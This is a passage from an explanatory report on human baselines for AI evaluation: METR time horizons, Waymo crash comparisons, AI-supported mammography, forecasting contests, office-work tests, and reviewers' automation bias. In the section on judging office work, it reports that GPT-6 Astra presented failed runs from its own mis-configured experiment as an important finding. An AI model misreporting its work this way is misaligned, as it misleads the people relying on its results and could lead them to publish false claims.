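This agent's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. For the models Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

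The horizon also depends on the type of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen.

### Whose working time it is

METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. The original paper used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

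These people know the field but not the project. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters by giving contractors real problems from METR's own code. On the four problems with times for both groups, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Four problems are too few for a reliable ratio, but the results support METR's advice to read a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer, since an experienced employee might finish it much faster.

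On short tasks, people spend much of the measured time on things other than the problem itself. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

That may be one reason human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

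### Choices that move the result

Dropping failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. In the example, the fourth person worked for five hours without finishing, which suggests the task can take longer than two hours. METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460 on its main set of software tasks, and on the longer tasks the success rate was often below 50%.

The time limit adds to the problem. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR mostly stopped attempts at eight hours. Because only runs under eight hours count, a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours would get about the same measured length as one that takes them 1 to 100 hours.

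ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that accounting for failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa and colleagues averaged completion times with the geometric mean because a few very slow attempts affect it less than the arithmetic mean, and because it predicts agents' success better. For times of 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the arithmetic mean is 2 hours 20 minutes. Across METR's tasks, using the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%. More skilled baseliners would finish faster, which would shorten every horizon.

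None of this changes the trend much. If every task length doubles, every model's horizon doubles too, and the doubling time stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation.

An error that grows with task length could change the trend, and the long tasks have the weakest human data. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR used estimates for the other 26.

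In March 2026, METR examined how far off such figures might be, using tasks that had either several human times or both an estimate and a human time. About 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. With this much noise, the tasks that look longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

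The task contributor gives a reason to distrust some of the estimates. Nobody completed that person's task in a timed run, so the main evidence for its length was the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they reported honestly, but also notes that METR's data lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

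When the contributor removed all tasks with estimated human times from the 2025 analysis, the trend hardly changed, possibly because models failed most of those tasks. That is less reassuring now that models succeed on long tasks. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look too short compared with the rest. The public data don't show whether this happened.

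### How precise a horizon is

In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculated the interval by re-estimating the horizon on many random resamples of the tasks and attempts. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In January 2026, METR used a larger task suite and revised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes, with a narrower interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes.

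The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was harder to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and Opus 4.6 could already do most of them.

With so few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR's March analysis recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon was 9 hours, compared with 12 for the real one. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the publicly available tasks had a larger effect, cutting the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

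These intervals don't account for errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in each task's length would widen them by 14%. An error shared across the times is more serious, because if METR's baseliners as a group were as unusual as individual baseliners often are, all horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

### The baseliners' own horizon

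METR can fit the same curve to people's success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that METR's baseliners had a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, even though they could be paid for up to eight hours on a task. In the same paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, so a literal reading would put o3 ahead of skilled professionals in early 2025.

Kwa and colleagues reject that reading and attribute much of the gap to how they paid people. A baseliner who got stuck could often earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up and moving on. Others lacked the expertise a task needed, and some seemed to stop because they were bored or interrupted. Pay and boredom don't affect an agent, so METR considers the 1.5 hours artificially low.

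Critics argue that if people don't succeed on half of all eight-hour tasks, an AI system shouldn't have to do so to be called human-level. They would instead compare the agent's success rate with people's at each task length, and define the agent's horizon as the length at which people start to do better.

This can give very different results, because people's success declines more slowly as tasks get longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Hamilton that fitted the curve

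S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

to METR's data, where S is the chance of success, s sets the time scale and a smaller κ means a slower decline. Hamilton found a κ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Suppose a person and a model both succeed on half of the tasks of some length. On tasks eight times as long, these values imply a success rate of 22% for the person and between 1% and 9% for the model.

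By METR's own logistic curves, GPT-5 would beat the baseliners on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's success rate fell with task length almost as slowly as people's, so its curve doesn't cross theirs until 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. Nobody takes that figure literally, and it is very sensitive to the human data. The baseliners' curve implies a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task. If better-motivated people would succeed on 50% of such tasks, the curves would cross at 36 minutes.

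The slow decline may not be good evidence about human persistence either. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that a curve fitted across many tasks can't separate what happens during a task from differences between tasks. If some eight-hour tasks are easy to get right and others are nearly impossible, overall success will decline slowly even if nobody becomes more reliable as they work. A mix of determined baseliners and ones who quit early could have the same effect.

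The critics are right that a 50% horizon doesn't show whether an agent is better or worse than people. METR uses people to measure task length, and the 50% is a fixed threshold with no known connection to how often people succeed. But the existing data can't support the critics' alternative, because METR didn't pay people in a way that encouraged them to keep trying.

METR's explanation also matters for its own measure. Dropping failed attempts does little harm if people failed mostly because of pay and boredom, but if they failed because the tasks were hard, the measured lengths are too short, which matters most for the long tasks. Kwa and colleagues accept that some of this bias is likely. To find out which explanation is right, METR would need to pay people to persist and match them to tasks within their expertise.

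### What METR can measure now

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite of 228 tasks. The title of its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

METR's update adds tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither gives an uncertainty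 interval for the one-week figure.

METR also added work that a program can't easily score. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a week on tasks with checkable answers therefore doesn't mean a model can do a week of a researcher's work.

Better human data for such long tasks would be expensive. METR had already spent more than $150,000 timing people for the original paper, a co-author wrote in reply to the task contributor's notes. At the $119 an hour that TasteVal paid its experts, one 40-hour attempt would cost $4,760, and three attempts at each of 30 tasks would cost about $428,000. If half of the attempts failed, METR would need twice as many to get three successes per task.

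## Taking the baseline from ordinary work

METR's baseliners often gave up because they had little incentive to persist, which made them look less capable than they probably are at work. A staged test can also have the opposite effect. A caseworker in a test reviews 100 claims in a quiet room, knowing that someone will mark every answer, but at work has a long queue, a ringing phone and usually nobody checking the answers.

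The mix of cases in a test differs from ordinary work too. In breast screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, so researchers usually add scans that show cancer to a test. A radiologist who expects many cancers may flag more scans than in ordinary work.

A field baseline is a human baseline taken from records or trials of ordinary work instead of a staged test. It includes the interruptions and the rare cases, but researchers who rely on records can't choose which cases people handled. Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers made errors on 6% of last year's claims: 2% of the simple ones and 12% of the complex ones, which made up 40% of the total. The new system gets mostly simple claims, with only 10% complex, and makes errors on 4%. It seems to beat the caseworkers, but on the same mix they would have made errors on

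0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%.

The office therefore has to reweight its records before it compares them with the system's results. It also has to allow for errors that nobody noticed or recorded.

### Human crash rates for Waymo's roads

Both problems arise with driverless cars. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and its safety data hub compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The human baseline comes from police crash records and official estimates of how many miles people drive. It covers only passenger vehicles on the types of road being compared, which exclude freeways.

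Crash rates also vary within a county and tend to be higher in dense districts, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each area by the share of its miles driven there, much as the benefits office reweighted its claims. Baselines also differ between cities. For crashes with a reported injury, the baseline is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

The rates must also count the same thing. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so its rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure as the baseline would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

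The last correction is for crashes that are not reported to the police. Waymo has to report even minor contact that causes damage, whereas the US road safety regulator estimates that 60% of human drivers' property-damage crashes and 32% of their injury crashes go unreported. Waymo adjusts the human rate for injury crashes to account for this. If police records contain 68% of those crashes, dividing a recorded rate of about 2.56 by 0.68 gives an adjusted rate of 3.77.

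By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The rates below are crashed vehicles per million miles, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Human baseline | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, so the correction doesn't explain Waymo's lead. Waymo doesn't correct the other two outcomes, because nobody has a good estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported. If people fail to report some of these crashes, the true human rates are higher and Waymo's lead is larger.

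The 95% reduction is less certain than the other figures because it rests on about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the human baseline. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only if it can obtain a police report that confirms it, and marks the rest as "unknown". Three more serious crashes among the unknowns would lower the reduction to about 90%. Serious crashes are also far too few to estimate a separate rate for deaths.

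Some safety advocates call the data incomplete, according to Hawkins (2026). The size of the lead also depends on which crashes are counted, which is one reason for caution. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes of all kinds. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) refocused its website on the most severe outcomes. It still offers figures for minor collisions as downloads, but most visitors will see only the more favourable figures for severe outcomes.

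Waymo's cars are newer than many of the cars people drive, but this explains little of the difference in injury claims. Swiss Re, an insurer, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which don't depend on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

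The objection that the human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers is harder to answer. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on the status quo, which is a sensible comparison for a city deciding whether to allow its taxis. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober professional driver needs a different comparison. Waymo says public data don't show how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. For the same reason, Waymo can't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

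Waymo's lead over human drivers also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected from the human baseline. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes, almost half of its injury crashes, against 169 expected. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead of the rates, so it doesn't need mileage, and it covers every company that files reports. Its results are consistent with the large reduction at intersections, but a mix of crashes can't show whether a company's cars crash less often overall.

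### Mammograms read with and without AI

A randomised trial avoids much of this adjustment, because chance decides which cases each side gets. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening supported by AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram as part of their normal work, and their results are the field baseline.

Lund University explains that in the AI group, a system marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Radiologists still read every scan, so the trial compared two ways of working rather than comparing AI to radiologists.

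Comparing the two groups requires knowing how many cancers screening missed in each, as well as how many it found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore also counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of the combined total that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

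| | Two radiologists | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | about 5.0 | about 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | about 80% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

HealthDay (2026) gives the interval cancer rates, and epocrates, a medical reference service, gives the specificity and the 73.8%. The approximate figures are calculated from these and from the 29% increase in cancers found, which ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports from an earlier analysis.

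According to the press text on ecancer, AI support reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The rates match that figure, but they correspond to only about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, so the true effect could be anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 19% more. The non-inferiority trial supports the more modest conclusion that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure.

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Some of those cancers might never have caused symptoms, and finding them would raise sensitivity without helping the patient. The press text describes the additional cancers as clinically relevant and reports fewer aggressive and advanced cancers in the following two years, which makes it less likely, for most of them, that they would never have caused symptoms.

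The number of screen readings fell by 44%. Giving every woman one reading instead of two would have cut it by 50%, so nearly nine in ten women in the AI group probably had a single reading. This reduction matters because the specialty has too few radiologists. Specificity didn't fall.

The trial can't show how accurate the AI system would have been alone, or whether the risk scores or the marks helped more. Its human baseline applies only where two radiologists normally read each scan. A hospital that uses one radiologist per scan would start from a different level of accuracy and have fewer readings to save. The method is also slow. The workload results came out in 2023 and the interval cancer results in January 2026, when the AI system was at least two and a half years old.

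### Forecasts of events that haven't happened yet

Forecasting has the opposite problem to screening. Researchers can easily find thousands of past questions with known answers, but those answers may be in a model's training data or turn up in its web searches. Microsoft's researchers barred physicians from searching the web for a similar reason.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this by asking about future events. A typical question in early 2026 asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. The answers can't leak because they don't exist yet, so both people and bots can use any sources they like. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, outside developers enter the bots, and hand-picked professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as a human baseline.

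In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026. The p-value was 0.935, so a gap at least this large would be very likely by chance even if the teams were equally good. This p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly six points either side of the measured gap, so either team could be several points better.

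The professionals' lead fell from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 points in spring 2026. The small change since spring could be chance, but the fall from 20 points is far larger than the uncertainty in the latest result.

The comparison also depends on which forecasters are included. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the tie applies only to the best bots. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A company that can hire one of those four may still do better with a person, although some of the four's lead may be luck because there were so few questions.

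Using past questions can cause problems even when no answers have leaked. FutureSearch, which tests models on such questions, couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 5 had an advantage from training that ended closer to the events. Knowing the recent news could help a model search better, even if it didn't know what happened next. Live questions test what each model can find out at the time, although models still differ in what they already know.

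The main weakness of live questions is that researchers have to wait for the answers, which favours questions about the near future. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, and reports that the firm hasn't found language models to equal its best human forecasters in client work. Good Judgment, a forecasting firm, has an interest in that conclusion and describes its sample as small. But it is right that a tie between models and humans on questions about the next few months is weak evidence of how they would compare on forecasts for the next ten years.

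The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also suggests a tie, in a separate comparison of models with superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that the best AI systems are close to the best people on the kinds of question tested.

### Judging office and research work

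Reports, charts and research plans can't be checked against a known answer, such as a diagnosis or an election result, so someone has to judge their quality. In OpenAI's GDPval test, a professional and a model do the same task, and other experts compare the results without knowing which is which. The human baseline is the professional's finished work.

Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes how OpenAI built the test with professionals who had an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks come from 44 occupations in nine sectors. One task is to write a formal report to a police chief about buying new rifles. The test covers only occupations that are mostly digital, so it excludes manual trades such as electrical work.

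The research group Epoch AI instead asks whether a model's work would be good enough for Epoch to use. It began with one researcher's own tasks because, it explained, conventional benchmarks all seemed to be running into the same bottlenecks. The models failed every task. By October 2026, the test had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

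Epoch scores each piece of work by the percentage of Epoch's requirements for employees that it meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models averaged 65%. Epoch later tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard.

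A high average score can hide a mistake that makes the work unusable. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who didn't check the set-up might have published a false result.

The two tests can give different results for the same work. Suppose a model's report meets nine of ten requirements and a professional's meets eight. In a blind comparison, the experts would probably prefer the model's report, and GDPval would count that as a win. By Epoch's standard, both reports would need corrections. A model could therefore win most comparisons with professionals without producing anything that an employer could use unchecked.

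The tasks also differ in how much the model has to find out for itself. GDPval's tasks come with instructions and often reference files, while Epoch's require models to gather context and use tools. On Epoch's tasks, models did worst when they had to exercise judgement or pick up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many of Epoch's past graphics, whereas an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

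Epoch's test has only eleven tasks, all from one research organisation, so it can't represent office work in general. Epoch also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing the task was a sensible way to keep the test difficult, but it means the models' failure to meet the standard partly reflects which tasks remain.

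More importantly, Epoch expects its staff to score 100%, but it didn't measure whether they do. An employee's first draft might also fall short, and a colleague would then send it back. To get a human baseline, Epoch would have to mix its employees' first drafts with the models' and have someone score them all without knowing who wrote which. Its current results show that the models' work still needs correcting, but not how much more than a person's.

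## How well people catch a machine's errors

A machine's error does little harm if a reviewer corrects it before anyone relies on the work. But reviewers miss errors, and they also introduce some into work that was correct.

### When review reduces errors

At the benefits office, where the system's error rate is 4%, review reduces the total number of errors only if the catch rate, c, is more than 24 times the rate of false overrides, f. For any error rate e, reviewers correct a share c × e of all outputs and make a share f × (1 − e) wrong, so the condition is

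c / f > (1 − e) / e.

Suppose a system gets 400 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong decisions but override 5% of the correct ones. They fix 240 errors and add 480, so 640 wrong decisions go out instead of 400. The reviewers' catch rate is 12 times their rate of overriding correct decisions, and it would have to be 24 times that rate to keep the number of errors from rising.

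The condition also limits how many correct outputs reviewers can afford to override, because nobody can catch more than 100% of the errors:

| System's error rate | c must exceed f by a factor of | Highest f at which a perfect catch rate would break even |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 43% |
| 10% | 9 | 11% |
| 4% | 24 | 4.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0% |

At an error rate of 4%, a reviewer who overrides 5% of correct decisions makes the total worse even by catching every error.

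This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If an uncaught error does ten times as much harm as a false override, the office can divide the required factor by ten, to 2.4. The same reviewers, with their ratio of 12, would then easily pass. The condition is also easier to meet if the office reviews only the claims most likely to be wrong, since e is higher among those claims.

### The threshold for objecting

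A reviewer who objects more readily will catch more errors but also override more correct decisions. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from the reviewer's ability to tell right from wrong. It assumes that each decision causes the reviewer some doubt, and that the reviewer objects when the doubt passes a threshold. Wrong decisions cause more doubt on average, but a correct decision can sometimes cause more doubt than a wrong one.

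The theory calls the distance between the two averages sensitivity, or d′. Unlike the sensitivity of a screening test, it doesn't depend on the threshold. If doubt follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong decisions, then

d′ = z(c) − z(f),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of the curve. For a catch rate of 60% and false overrides of 5%, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9.

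The office's reviewers could keep that sensitivity and change only their threshold. The expected results for a month are:

| Threshold | Catch rate | False overrides | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 5% | 240 | 480 | 640 |
| Higher | 44% | 2% | 175 | 192 | 417 |
| Higher still | 33% | 1% | 134 | 96 | 362 |
| Best for total errors | 23% | 0.4% | 94 | 42 | 348 |

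The reviewers help most when they let more than three-quarters of the errors through. A manager who looked only at catch rates would prefer the reviewers in the first row, who make the office's decisions much worse. Reviewers need greater sensitivity (d′) to catch more errors without adding others. With a d′ of 2.9 and the best threshold, they would catch 64% of the errors and leave about 197 errors.

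### Why people miss rare errors

When something is rare, people tend to need stronger evidence before they report seeing it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. Laboratory studies typically include a target in half of the images. When researchers make targets rare and change nothing else, the share that people miss can rise from 10% to 30–40%. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices.

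Caruso and colleagues describe a leading account that involves two thresholds. Searchers want more evidence before they call something a target, and they may also give up sooner on an image where they have found nothing. Most of the change in results comes from how much evidence people need before they object, while their sensitivity stays about the same.

A second reviewer may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) also found that people missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced both kinds of error. But in one experiment where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and adding judgements increased the share missed. If three reviewers each catch 40% of errors independently, a majority vote catches 35%. Overriding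 the machine whenever any reviewer objects would catch 78%, but would also overturn many more correct decisions.

Feedback can strengthen the effect, because people who learn after each case whether they were right are constantly reminded that most cases contain no target. In several of the studies Caruso and colleagues discuss, people raised their threshold only when they received this feedback. Reviewers in a benefits office rarely learn whether they were right, so the effect may be weaker there. Other experiments used feedback to lower the threshold, for example by inserting a short run of cases with frequent targets. A lower threshold helps the office only if the extra errors caught outweigh the extra false overrides.

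It is therefore risky to assume that a catch rate measured on one system will hold for another. If the office replaces its system with one that makes errors on 1% of claims, the same reviewers may well catch a smaller share of the errors.

### Following the machine's answer

Reviewers usually start with the machine's answer, whereas people searching an image for a weapon start without one. Seeing the machine's answer first can cause automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation and later found in medicine. One suggested cause is that people save effort. *Black Box Warning* quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to process all the information they have. The machine's answer can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little.

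*Augmentation or erosion?* calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of the bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, they saw a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
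|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The second column of figures is the catch rate, and the first shows that all three groups rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions. If these rates applied across the 40 mammograms, the least experienced radiologists would have rated about 62% correctly and the most experienced about 71%. Accepting every suggestion would have given 70%, so the most experienced group would have barely improved on the machine's results, and the other two groups would have made them worse.

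Experience often helps people catch a machine's errors, but not always. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals the same data-science assessment and the same AI agent to help them. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, while experts more often left work unfinished so they could check the agent's output. But in a study of 50 professional mammogram readers described in The Transmitter, the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection, whose prompts can draw skilled readers away from cancers they would have found unaided.

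Catch rates vary widely in other medical studies. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) reports that in 2004, experienced readers failed to overrule wrong advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

When a reviewer and a model make the same mistake, automation bias isn't always the cause, because the case may simply be hard. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* used a real AI model instead of planted errors. Eight pathologists each reviewed 115 cases with the model's help, for a total of 920 reviews. They missed the diagnosis in 35 reviews, and the model was also wrong in 19 of those, which came from only six cases. For five of the 19 reviews, spread across four cases, the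 pathologist found the cancer when working without AI. There is less reason to blame the model's advice for the other 14.

### When the evidence contradicts the machine

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether people follow a machine only because they lack better evidence, by giving physicians direct evidence that an AI was wrong. Across two experiments, 223 physicians decided whether to give an invented drug to 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were unrelated to how patients responded.

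In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. The physicians saw each patient's outcome immediately after deciding. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
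| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

By following the labels, physicians missed some of the evidence about the drug. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. Missing evidence is a weaker explanation for their errors in the second experiment, where the average physician left 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw most of them recover without the drug, but still rated it as moderately effective for that group.

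Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have behaved sensibly. They knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them that the AI was experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The participants also came from an online platform and were doctors only by their own account. In an earlier study, the same researchers found the same pattern among ordinary internet users without attributing the labels to an AI, so people may trust any official-looking label, whether a machine or a person assigned it.

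In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10. They told the teachers, at random, that either a colleague or an algorithm had given the grade. The exercise had five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out the right grade by counting. The right grade was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others.

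When the right grade was 8, the teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had graded the work, and 1.59 if they thought an algorithm had. Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, in a regression. When the right grade was 2, it made no clear difference whether teachers thought the grade came from a colleague or an algorithm. The teachers therefore deferred more to the machine only when it was too harsh. If benefits reviewers behave in the same way, they would be worst at correcting wrong refusals. But marking one exercise in a survey is very different from deciding whether somebody gets an income, and the teachers' only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

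Errors remained under both labels, which matters more than the effect of the label. A teacher who left the grade at 5 would be off by three points, so on average even the teachers who thought a colleague had graded the work removed only about half of that error.

### Physicians with a failing AI

A randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether physicians notice when a system breaks down. In the study, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0% (Neely, 2026, *A human in the loop is not a control*). The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked.

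Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so the physicians' 58% accuracy means they corrected 58% of the errors. That is better than the headline suggests, but a system that is always wrong should be easy to distrust.

In the first block, the physicians were right 81% of the time, but they would have been right 90% of the time by accepting every AI answer. They must therefore have overridden at least 10% of the AI's correct answers, and 21% if they caught all of its errors. When an AI is wrong 10% of the time, review lowers accuracy unless the share of errors caught is at least nine times the share of correct answers overridden, and for these physicians it was at most about five times.

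The physicians therefore rejected too many answers from a good system and accepted too many from a bad one. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar pattern, in which physicians dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impression and accept wrong ones that fit it. Telling reviewers to trust the machine less, or more, would fix one of these problems but worsen the other.

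### Choices with no wrong answer

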